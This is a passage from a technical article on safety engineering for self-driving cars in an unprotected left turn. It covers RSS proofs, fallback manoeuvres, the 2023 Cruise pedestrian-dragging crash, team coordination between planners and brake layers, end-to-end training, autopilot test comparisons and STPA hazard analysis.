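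The proof also assumes that the measured positions and speeds of other vehicles are correct. If tracking puts the oncoming car at 40 mph when its real speed is 44 mph, the oncoming driver needs 60 m to stop instead of 52 m, and a check of the rule would not detect the error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately, proposing at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a target of one fatality per billion hours. This claim depends on the subsystems failing independently.

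### Proofs for manoeuvres that must reach a goal

RSS software does not always include the rules for crossing traffic. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, behaved dangerously at an intersection even with an RSS library as a safeguard. The library was essentially applying the rule for following another car.

The basic rules also say little about where a car should end up. A car that pulls over has to cross lanes and stop at a particular place, and *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that avoiding collisions is necessary but not enough for this. In 2022, Hasuo and colleagues introduced goal-aware RSS, which proves statements of the form

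{*A*} α {*B*} : *S*

This means that if condition *A* holds when the car starts manoeuvre α, the manoeuvre finishes with goal *B* achieved, and safety condition *S* holds throughout. If the goal of one manoeuvre is the starting condition of the next, the two proofs combine into one. Engineers can therefore split a pull-over into lane changes and a stop, then work backwards from the final goal to find what must be true before the first step.

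The same method applies to the left turn. Suppose people are in a crosswalk that begins 7 m beyond the conflict zone, so the 5 m long car has to stop between the two. It should stop with its front bumper 6 m past the zone, which leaves 1 m free at each end. Braking at 6 m/s² from 6 m/s takes 3 m, so the car must start braking when its front bumper is 3 m past the zone. It reaches that point 4.0 s after leaving the waiting position if it accelerates to 6 m/s and then holds that speed. Its rear bumper leaves the zone 0.4 s later.

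The car may therefore start only if the space beyond the zone is free and no oncoming car can arrive within 4.4 s. With the delay and the usual margin, the required gap is 6.4 s instead of 6.1 s. A rule based only on the oncoming car would leave out both the longer gap and the need for free space.

Haydon and colleagues automated part of this work for intersections. Their method models each vehicle separately, combines the models and searches for a starting condition that guarantees safety. They tested it on a right turn across an oncoming car, the equivalent manoeuvre where traffic keeps left. In their experiments the resulting rule was safe, as the proof predicts, and not overly cautious. It still assumes that the other driver follows the rules.

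A car can also keep both kinds of backup. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a layered form of Simplex that first tries a backup that reaches its goal, then one that only avoids collisions.

### Choosing a minimal-risk manoeuvre

When an ADS can no longer continue driving, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre to reach a "minimal-risk condition", usually a stop. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

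Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street, but a car that stops in the conflict zone blocks oncoming traffic. The best fallback therefore depends on the phase of the turn, just as the arbiter's priorities do. A car that is approaching can pull over, and one that is waiting can stay where it is. A car that has started turning should stop before the zone if it still can, and otherwise leave the zone before stopping, unless something blocks the exit.

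The choice also depends on what still works. Cruise's robotaxis used five degraded states, which Cruise (2024) published in an investigation report. The last column of the table applies them to the running example, assuming a fault 3 s after the start, when the car is moving at 6 m/s and needs another 8 m to clear the zone.

| State | What the car can still do | Cruise's fallback | Likely result in the turn |
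|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | Carry on until the end of the shift | Completes the turn |
| 2 | Drive, with restrictions if needed | Finish the trip, then return for repair | Completes the turn |
| 3 | Pull over | Stop in a safe place at the roadside | Leaves the zone, then stops |
| 4 | Use the backup driving functions | Slow gradually and steer out of high-risk areas such as intersections | Depends on how hard it brakes |
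| 5 | Stop, with the main driving functions lost | Stop quickly in its lane | Stops in the zone |

In state 4, braking at 2 m/s² would stop the car after 9 m, with its rear bumper 1 m clear of the zone. It would leave the zone 5.0 s after starting. With the 6.1 s gap, the oncoming car is due at 5.6 s, so the turning car would just get out in time. In state 5, braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car after 3 m, entirely inside the zone.

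A planner should therefore check before the commit point that the backup could finish the turn alone. The backup would need a stored path out of the intersection and enough steering and braking to follow it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a minimal-risk manoeuvre made a crash much worse. At 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were driving straight across Market Street in San Francisco, side by side. A pedestrian had entered the far crosswalk against the signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, and its driver drove away.

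Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. The table follows Exponent's reconstruction and gives times relative to the robotaxi's impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is about 6.6 m from the point of impact |
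| −0.3 s | The ADS classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The ADS commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to move again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts it in a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The ADS had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the robotaxi's route and did not check whether the two might hit each other. Exponent calculates that braking would have kept the robotaxi from hitting her only if commanded by −0.78 s, and says a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman emphasises that the ADS could have avoided her if it had responded as soon as she entered the robotaxi's lane. He also criticises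 the ADS for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing that lane earlier, on the prediction that she would be out of the way in time.

The more serious failure came after the impact. The collision detection system used the latest tracking data to work out where the robotaxi had been hit. The robotaxi's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the robotaxi instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

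Cruise's software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane edge wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The robotaxi drove on and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

A side camera captured her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the ADS did not track them after the impact. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the manoeuvre had already begun. The robotaxi stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

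Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind the crash. Each part worked as designed, and the pull-over would have been reasonable after a real side impact. The design lacked a check that nobody was under the car. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a crash until it has accounted for every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a later summary, adds that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

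Cruise's handling of the crash then badly damaged the company. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, staff played or tried to play a full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead the regulators, but it did not interview them.

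On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon stopped driving nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, other senior staff left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise says it has updated the software to address the causes. General Motors, its majority owner, announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

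### Errors that the planner and the safety layer share

Cruise's collision detection system based its decision on tracking data that was already wrong. A safety layer that uses the planner's object list has the same weakness. If an oncoming car is missing from the list, the planner starts the turn and the safety layer approves it, no matter how rigorously the layer's rules have been proved.

Giving the layer its own perception does not fully solve this, because recognising other road users usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a safety layer for a self-driving car is hard to build without it. They propose placing as little trust as possible in any one learned component. The first safety layer may use machine learning, but simpler or different systems check it, in a chain that ends with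 conventional software that engineers can verify fully.

A safety layer with its own sensors protects against a failed camera or a badly aligned lidar. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had such a layer, an emergency braking system with its own radar, but Uber's team had switched it off. But sensors on the same car share its viewpoint, so a vehicle turning left from the opposite direction can hide an oncoming car from all of them.

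Interpreting sensor data by more than one method helps when the data are good but one interpretation is wrong. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to recognise an unusual vehicle. A program that groups neighbouring lidar points into solid objects can detect the vehicle without recognising what it is, though it still depends on the lidar.

Simpler checks need less information. Two of them worked in the October 2023 crash, although both acted late. The robotaxi braked before the impact because something occupied the space ahead, even though the ADS was no longer tracking a pedestrian there. The wheel-rotation check later ended the dragging without detecting a person. Otherwise, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

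In the left turn, a simple check could use a separate radar to detect anything approaching the conflict zone too fast or too close, without identifying what it is. This leads to more false alarms, because the check may also react to harmless objects. It can therefore have full authority to brake only before the commit point. After that point, it should be able to stop the car only for something in the car's path, and only on stronger evidence.

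## Giving all the parts one objective

A planner and a safety layer can work against each other because engineers score them on different things, such as turns completed and collisions avoided. One remedy is to score every part on the same result, a safe and timely turn. The parts then share a goal, but each still acts on its own information.

### A team with one reward

The standard model of this problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It extends the POMDP, in which one planner makes every decision, to several units that each make their own decisions.

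| Element | In the left turn |
|---|---|
| Units | The planner and the brake layer, a safety layer that can only brake |
| State | The position and speed of every road user, the signal and the car's own motion |
| Actions | The planner goes or waits; the brake layer brakes or does nothing |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the state and both actions |
| Observations | The planner receives the object list; the brake layer receives its own radar data |
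| Reward | One number for the whole car, which depends on the state and both actions |
| Horizon | The number of decisions in the turn |

Each unit has a policy, a rule that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action. The aim is to find the set of policies that maximises the expected total reward:

maximise E[Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)]

where *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, and *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the actions of the two units.

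Finding the best policies is extremely hard. Suppose each of two units has two actions and two possible observations, and makes its first decision before observing anything. Over four decisions, a policy must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, so each unit has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible policies and the pair has about a billion. Over ten decisions, or one second at 10 Hz, each unit has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete even with two units, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

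A single planner can summarise its observations as a belief about the road, but a unit in a team also has to account for what the other units have observed and what they will do.

A small example shows how this goes wrong. The car creeps forward while the planner waits, staying short of the conflict zone. The brake layer's radar falsely detects an object just ahead. The table gives the shared reward.

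| | Brake layer does nothing | Brake layer brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner goes | 10 (the car completes the turn) | −100 (the car stops in the conflict zone) |
| Planner waits | 0 (the car keeps creeping) | −1 (the car stops needlessly, short of the zone) |

The planner has found a long gap, and the brake layer intervenes in only one turn in 1,000. The planner goes because going is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 ≈ 9.9 on average, while waiting is worth about zero.

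The brake layer does not receive the planner's decision. When its radar reports an object, the car is waiting 95% of the time and turning 5% of the time. Only one report in twenty is real, but failing to brake for a real object scores −400. Braking for a real object scores 0 if the car is waiting and −100 if it is turning. On average, braking scores −5.9 and doing nothing scores −19.5, so the brake layer brakes. Together, the planner's choice and the brake layer's choice produce the worst result in the table.

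Both units maximised the same reward, and both calculated correctly. If the brake layer had also received a message that the car was already turning, braking would have been worth −100 and doing nothing −10.5. Sending that message every time would raise the average score per radar report from −5.9 to −1.4.

### Separate units and a coordinator

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues against treating a group of AI systems as a single agent and ignoring its internal divisions. The paper is about catastrophic risk from advanced AI and fleets of machines, but the argument also applies to the sub-systems of one car.

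Units are "operationally separated" if each has fast internal connections between its sensors, processors and actuators but only slow connections to the others. Treating such a group as one agent hides the problems of how much freedom each unit should have and which unit is responsible for what. Making each unit serve its owner well on its own is not enough either, because the units can still interfere with one another.

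A brake module with its own radar and processor fits the definition. Perception and planning networks on the same computer may not, because they can exchange large amounts of data in every frame. So engineers can choose where to put some of the divisions in a car.

Critch and Krueger propose a coordinator for units that remain separate. The coordinator is a unit that has no actuators and acts only by communicating. In the left turn, it could tell every other unit whether the car is waiting, moving but still able to stop, committed or clear of the zone. The units can use this information to avoid issuing conflicting commands, rather than relying on an arbiter to choose between them afterwards.

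The coordinator's messages also have to arrive on time. In the running example, a brake layer that acts on a message 0.1 s old could start braking 0.1 s after the commit point, and the car would stop about half a metre inside the zone. The coordinator can avoid this by sending the expected time of the commit point in advance. Each unit needs a default action for when the messages stop.

They also describe norms, which are constraints on each unit that keep the group working even when a unit's own calculation favours something else. One example is the rule that a brake layer may stop a car already committed to the turn only for something in the car's path.

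The units can also learn what information to send each other. Critch and Krueger describe methods that train units together and then run them separately. Sukhbaatar and colleagues treated a group of units as one neural network with a few narrow connections. On four tasks, this network did better than both the same units without communication and a fully connected network. Foerster and colleagues sent the training signal backwards through the communication channel, so the sender learned which messages helped the receiver. None of these methods includes a theory of how much coordination is enough.

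### How a planning error trains the perception system

Joint training applies the same idea inside the car. Perception turns sensor data into features *z*, prediction turns these into futures *y*, and the planner turns both into a path τ. A loss *L* measures how bad the path is. The chain rule of calculus then shows how a small change in a perception parameter θ would change the loss:

∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*L*/∂τ × (∂τ/∂*z* + ∂τ/∂*y* × ∂*y*/∂*z*) × ∂*z*/∂θ

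The two terms in brackets represent perception's direct effect on the path and its effect through prediction. Training repeatedly changes θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, using many recorded or simulated drives.

In the running example, the oncoming car is 110 m away, and an error of 1 m/s in its speed changes the arrival time about six times as much as an error of 1 m in its distance. If the planning loss depends on arrival time, perception therefore receives a training signal about six times as strong for speed. A parked car that has no effect on the path produces no signal. The planner-centred metrics described earlier also measure how perception errors affect the plan, but joint training uses that effect to change the detector.

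The calculation fails if any step in the chain is an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose perception drops every object with a confidence score below 0.5. Raising a missed car's score from 0.30 to 0.31 then changes nothing in the plan, so training on the planning loss doesn't raise the score. Most jointly trained systems therefore pass learned features between stages instead of a finished object list.

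UniAD, from *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known early design. It has separate modules for tracking, mapping, predicting movement, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning. Each module passes on learned features and also produces an output that engineers can inspect. In simplified form, the training loss is

*L* = λ₁*L*(tracking) + λ₂*L*(map) + λ₃*L*(motion) + λ₄*L*(occupancy) + λ₅*L*(plan)

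The weights λ set how much each task counts. The planning loss combines the distance from the path a human driver took with a penalty for overlapping other road users. UniAD first trains tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then everything together for another 20. Once trained, the system still adjusts its planned path to avoid areas it predicts will be occupied, so even UniAD does not rely on joint training alone.

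### What companies have published

UniAD's planning results came from comparing its planned paths with recorded human driving. In this kind of test, called open-loop, the planned path doesn't affect what happens next. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple model relying mainly on the car's own motion could score about as well on the same data.

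Closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect the rest of the drive, are harder. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, includes left turns across oncoming traffic. UniAD completed about 16% of the routes successfully. *SimLingo* (2025), from the British company Wayve, reports about 67% for a system that combines camera images with a language model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

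The other companies' designs vary in how much structure they keep:

- **Waymo** published *EMMA* in 2024, a research model that plans from camera images. Training it on planning, object detection and road layout together gave better results on all three than training it on each alone. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which training signals pass through the whole model. It also produces explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks the planned path.
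- **Tesla** replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with one neural network in version 12 of its driver-assistance software, according to the release notes. In 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued that engineers cannot define a good boundary between perception and planning.
- **Nvidia** published *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a model that produces a written explanation together with its path. The company reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that produces only a path. Its production system also runs a conventional safety stack in parallel.

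None of these results shows how much of a system's safety comes from joint training. To measure that, a company would have to build a modular system and a jointly trained one with the same data and sensors, then test both on the same drives.

### Old conflicts inside one loss

Joint training does not remove the conflicts between local goals, because somebody still has to choose how much weight each goal gets in the loss. Suppose that raising one shared parameter would increase the detection loss at a rate of 3 and reduce the planning loss at a rate of 2. With equal weights, training lowers the parameter, which improves detection and makes planning worse. If planning gets twice the weight, the rates become 3 and 4, and training raises the parameter instead.

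The loss may also be a poor measure of safety. If it measures only the distance from a human driver's path, stopping 0.5 m past where the human stopped is no worse than stopping 0.5 m short, even if stopping past that point puts the car in the conflict zone. Adding a penalty for collisions helps, but the result depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted.

Rare cases have little effect on the average loss. Suppose one training drive in 10,000 contains an oncoming car hidden behind another car turning left from the opposite direction. A change that adds 100 to the loss in that drive raises the average by only 0.01. If the same change reduces the loss by 0.02 in every other drive, the average still falls, so the change is kept in training. Engineers can give rare drives more weight, but they must first recognise which ones matter.

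Joint training also makes faults harder to find. If a modular car turns into a gap that is too short, engineers may find in the log that the tracker estimated 17.0 m/s when the true speed was 17.9. In a jointly trained car, the features between perception and planning may be several hundred numbers, none of which is simply the speed. An output that engineers can inspect helps, but the planner may not use it, so the screen can show the oncoming car in the right place while the planned path ignores it. To check, engineers can alter the features for that car and see whether the plan changes.

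The effects of a repair can spread in the same way. Retraining shared features to fix an error in speed may change how the car responds to pedestrians, so the developer has to repeat tests the car has already passed. With a fixed interface between the tracker and the planner, engineers can replace the tracker alone, but they still have to test how the planner uses the new tracks.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) lists lower development costs and fewer defects from combining modules as advantages of end-to-end systems. The second advantage matters because several crashes and test failures described earlier came from parts that worked as designed.

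Modular systems also have trade-offs of this kind, such as the minimum confidence score for keeping an object. Engineers often set this score without measuring how it affects the turn, whereas a joint loss at least connects that choice to the planned path. An object list can also leave out something useful, such as an oncoming car's front wheels beginning to turn.

These are good arguments for letting training signals pass between perception and planning, but weaker ones for removing the inspectable outputs. Waymo's design keeps both the shared training signals and the inspectable outputs. A separate safety layer can limit the damage from a bad path, but it brings back the team problem, because the layer and the planner again act on different information.

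### Eight autopilots in the same tests

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compared four modular autopilots with four end-to-end ones in simulation. The modular ones were Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The end-to-end ones were InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which uses a language model.

Many simulated tests create crashes that no driver could avoid. Li and colleagues therefore designed tests in which a safe response always exists. Each has three vehicles:

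- The tested car starts at a set distance and speed before the conflict point and must give way.
- An arriving vehicle on the priority road drives at a constant speed, equal to the speed limit.
- A third vehicle stands still beyond the conflict point, on the tested car's route.

The team first measured how each autopilot brakes and accelerates. Let *x* be the tested car's distance from the conflict point and *v* its speed. *B*(*v*) is the distance it needs to stop, *TA* is the time it needs to reach the conflict point while accelerating, and *VA* is its speed when it gets there. The car can safely wait if

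*B*(*v*) ≤ *x*

It can safely go if it reaches the conflict point before the arriving vehicle and can then stop behind the stationary one:

*TA* ≤ distance of arriving vehicle / speed limit

*B*(*VA*) ≤ distance of stationary vehicle

The hardest test in which going is still safe is when both sides are equal. In the running example, the car needs 4.1 s to clear the whole conflict zone, so a vehicle arriving at the 40 mph speed limit must be at least 74 m away. The turning car leaves the zone at 8.2 m/s and needs 5.7 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². By then its front bumper is already 5 m beyond the zone, so the stationary vehicle must be at least 10.7 m beyond the zone.

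The team then varied the two distances around these limits, so that the right response changed from waiting to going. They ran each test of the end-to-end systems five times. The tests covered four types of road situation, none of them a left turn across oncoming traffic. The closest is a crossing with a yield sign, where the car must also cross traffic that has priority.

The table shows "transition safety failures", which happen where the autopilot should switch from caution to progress. The percentages are shares of the test cases. "Never goes" and "unsafe throughout" describe autopilots that failed at every combination of distances.

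| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign crossing | Traffic-light crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware (modular) | 18.0% | Never goes | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| CARLA (modular) | 9.0% | 17.5%; never goes from 2 of 4 starting states | 47.5% | Never goes from 2 of 4 starting states |
| LGSVL (modular) | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Unsafe throughout |
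| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE (end-to-end) | 9.5% | Never goes | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 6.8% | Never goes | 71.5% | Never goes |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 2.5% | Never goes | Unsafe throughout | Unsafe throughout |

All eight had transition failures in at least one situation, often because the autopilot overestimated the car's ability to reach the conflict point first. Li and colleagues suggest that the switch requires a precise calculation in a rare situation.

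MILE's merges from a standstill show that the problem can be limited to a narrow range of distances. With room to merge ahead, MILE waited safely when the arriving vehicle started 7.5 m away and merged safely when it started 12.5 m away. At 10 m, MILE crashed in all five runs, although it could have kept waiting.

End-to-end systems did better than modular ones in the merge, where their transition failures averaged 6%, compared with 15%. At the yield sign, the three end-to-end systems with a percentage averaged 66%, compared with 56% for the modular systems, and LMDrive failed throughout. The tests concentrate on difficult cases and many failures were traffic violations, so these figures are not crash rates. For instance, when MILE started from a standstill at the yield sign, it collided if the arriving vehicle was 2.5 m away. When that vehicle was 5 m to about 25 m away, MILE usually entered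 the junction while the other vehicle was there but did not hit it.

In the companion study, none of the four end-to-end systems showed safe, cautious behaviour at the yield sign, while three of the four modular ones did. Li and colleagues also found failures on simple tasks. MILE and LMDrive never overtook a stationary vehicle and could not change lanes even on an empty road. LMDrive sometimes turned right at an intersection when its route went straight on, then drove onto the sidewalk. Transfuser did not cross at the traffic light, which was reasonable because its top speed of 4 m/s was too low to clear the 20 m zone in the 5 s allowed.

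### Failing the easier test

The two groups differed most in what Li and colleagues call "irrational" failures, in which an autopilot passes a difficult test but fails an easier one where the other vehicles are farther away. Any safe response to the difficult test would also have been safe in the easier one.

| Autopilot | Situation | Irrational safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | Lane change | 3.9% |
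| InterFuser (end-to-end) | Merge | 1.7% |
| InterFuser (end-to-end) | Lane change | 3.8% |
| MILE (end-to-end) | Traffic-light crossing | 7.3% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | Merge | 4.9% |

LMDrive started a merge from a standstill with an arriving vehicle 35 m away. It merged safely in all five runs when a stationary vehicle was 40 m beyond the merge point. When the stationary vehicle was at 160 m, leaving far more room, LMDrive drove off the road in four of five runs.

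In another merge, LMDrive correctly went ahead of a vehicle 35 m away. When the testers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 m, LMDrive waited for both to pass. This was safe, but the second vehicle should not have changed its decision.

All four end-to-end systems had irrational safety failures, compared with one of the four modular systems. If the design made no difference and five of the eight systems had such failures by chance, all four end-to-end systems would be among the five about 7% of the time. The result is suggestive, but eight systems are too few to settle the question. Apollo also had a different irrational fault, waiting in 12.7% of its merge tests when it could safely have gone.

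These failures are especially worrying in a left turn because they can occur even when the gap looks large. Engineers usually test the hardest cases on the reasoning that a car that passes them should manage the easier ones, and these failures undermine that reasoning. Li and colleagues think engineers could in principle design a modular system to avoid such failures, but they find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee this for an end-to-end system.

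The comparison has important limits. The study tested four end-to-end research models from 2022 to 2024 and none of the newer company systems. The groups also differ in more than their training, because a simulator's built-in autopilot can normally read the exact positions of other vehicles, while an end-to-end system has to infer them from sensor data.

The tests can also miss simple faults. InterFuser and MILE passed many of the traffic-light tests partly because they did not obey the signal at all. Li and colleagues then found that both would drive through a red light.

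Modular systems also had a consistency problem. Li and colleagues checked whether an autopilot would complete a manoeuvre in the same way if they restarted it partway through. None of the eight did so reliably when accelerating, and only LGSVL did when braking. In one test, CARLA's autopilot approached a yield sign at 5.0 m/s and crossed safely. The team then started a new run 2.7 m into the manoeuvre, with every vehicle at the same position and speed as at that point in the first run. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently and hit the arriving vehicle.

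## Finding hazards and arguing that the combined system is safe

A driving test reveals a dangerous combination only if someone thinks to set it up, so engineers also search the design for hazards, preferably before building the car. That search has to cover how the parts interact, because a car can crash even when every part works as designed.

### What part-by-part analysis misses

The two traditional methods focus on faults. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up to the whole car. They score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

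A fault tree for "the turning car stops in the conflict zone" might include brakes applying themselves, a loss of drive and a loss of power. If each happened once in 10 million turns, the total would be about three in 10 million, because any one of them is enough to stop the car. But when a Cruise robotaxi stopped in mid-turn in June 2022, no part had failed. Its software had commanded braking, and the brakes worked as designed. An analyst who hadn't thought of that case would leave it out of the tree, and the calculated total would still be about three in 10 million.

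Bloomfield and Rushby call such accidents system failures, in which components meet their requirements but interact in a way nobody anticipated. The requirements themselves may also be wrong. Examples include the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software. They find that such failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. In the left turn, a boundary around the self-driving car leaves out the oncoming driver, whose reaction determines whether a stop in the conflict zone ends in a crash.

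The older methods are still useful for their original purpose. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), who work at the Chinese carmaker BYD, rate FMEA as excellent for the reliability of single components and poor for interactions between them in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*. They favour a different method for the interactions.

### STPA for the left turn

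System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method proposed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if nothing has broken.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, here the death or injury of anyone at the intersection. They then list the hazards, which are states of the car that could lead to a loss:

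- **H1:** the car is in the conflict zone when an oncoming vehicle arrives.
- **H2:** the car enters a crosswalk while someone is in it.
- **H3:** the car leaves its path and enters another lane.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information those commands are based on. The table shows a simplified version for the running example, including the brake layer from the earlier team example.

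| Source of commands | What it controls | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The path and speed that the controller follows | Object list, signals, the car's own motion |
| Brake layer | The brakes | Its own radar data |
| Controller | Steering, brakes and drive | Planned path, the car's own motion |
| Oncoming driver | The oncoming car | A view of the turning car |

Two problems are already visible. The controller and the brake layer both command the brakes, and the brake layer has no information about how far the turn has progressed.

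The third step takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways and turns each into a requirement. Applied to the brake layer, they look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement for the brake layer |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An oncoming car will arrive too soon, the turning car can still stop short of the zone, and nothing commands braking (H1) | Command braking in this situation |
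| Given | The car brakes after the commit point although its exit is clear (H1) | Do not command braking between the commit point and the exit unless something blocks the path ahead |
| Given at the wrong time | Braking starts 0.1 s after the commit point, and the car stops half a metre inside the zone (H1) | Send the command early enough for braking to start before the commit point |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release before the car has stopped, and it rolls into the zone (H1) | Hold the brakes until the car stands still and has a safe path |

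Zhong and colleagues add commands of the wrong strength and correct commands that the actuator carries out wrongly. Both matter in this turn because either can make the car brake more weakly than planned and stop inside the zone instead of short of it.

The last step is to find causes. BYD's version checks ten elements of the control loop: the controller, actuator, sensor and physical process, the four links between them, any other controller acting on the same process, and outside inputs. For "brake given after the commit point", possible causes include the following:

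- The layer's braking rule takes no account of the phase of the turn.
- Its commit point assumes a dry road, but the road is wet, so the real commit point came earlier.
- The message that the turn has begun arrives late.
- Its radar reports an object that is not there.
- The brakes respond slowly, so a command sent in time takes effect too late.
- It predicts that an oncoming car will turn across the exit, and the car goes straight on.

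An FMEA would probably find the radar error and the slow brakes. It could easily miss the braking rule, because the rule is a design decision that works as written. Each cause also needs its own remedy. For example, a faster radio link or data bus fixes the late message but not a wrong prediction.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't rank the hazards. It also covers only what the analysts include in their diagram of the control structure. If they leave out the oncoming driver, they will not ask what happens when that driver accelerates.

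### Several controllers at once

In the usual third step, analysts examine one command at a time, so they can easily overlook conflicts between commands. As with other feature interactions, there are too many combinations of commands to check them all.

Placke (2014) extended the method to handle this in the MIT thesis *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*. Analysts reuse the unsafe commands they have already found for each controller, and the extension helps them find where controllers may conflict. Placke, Thomas and Suo (2015), in *Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA*, explain that the extension can handle systems with many controllers because it finds unsafe combinations without a complete list of scenarios. It also works when different teams developed the controllers without coordinating.

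In the left turn, for example, the analysis of the planner would list "go" as unsafe if the car will not clear the zone, and the analysis of the brake layer would list "brake" as unsafe after the commit point. An analyst who compares the two can see that a brake command makes an earlier "go" unsafe, even if the gap was long enough when the planner chose to go.

The case study covered three driver-assistance functions. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on after the car stops, Engine Idle Stop switches off the engine at a standstill, and adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. All three can be active when a car stops and moves off again. Placke found conflicts that would have kept them from working properly on the road. A single case study can't show how many conflicts the method misses.

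The BYD team applied STPA to a whole car, analysing together everything that can move it sideways, including front and rear steering, lane keeping and stability control. One unsafe command in their analysis is that the ADS does not steer when the car needs to turn. Most of the causes they list are ordinary, such as a power failure, a worn camera lens or strong backlight. But one is a conflict in which stability control brakes the wheels unevenly and turns the car against the steering command. The team therefore requires the two functions to be evaluated together and defined so that they do not conflict. This requirement does not specify which function should take priority, so the engineers still have to design an arbiter or an allocator.

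STPA identified 67.7% more causes than FMEA in one of BYD's cases and 42.1% more than fault trees in another. These figures are weak evidence that STPA makes cars safer. The team didn't publish the underlying data, and STPA's list is longer partly because it covers more kinds of cause, such as hacking and human error. The figures also count trivial and deadly causes equally.

To rank the hazards, Zhong and colleagues add the risk rating from ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics. The rating combines severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm) into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. They rate the missing steering command on a city bend with pedestrians nearby at severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 2, which gives level C. The controllability score reflects that a driver may be able to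 step in. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, it would probably be 3, which would raise the same fault to level D.

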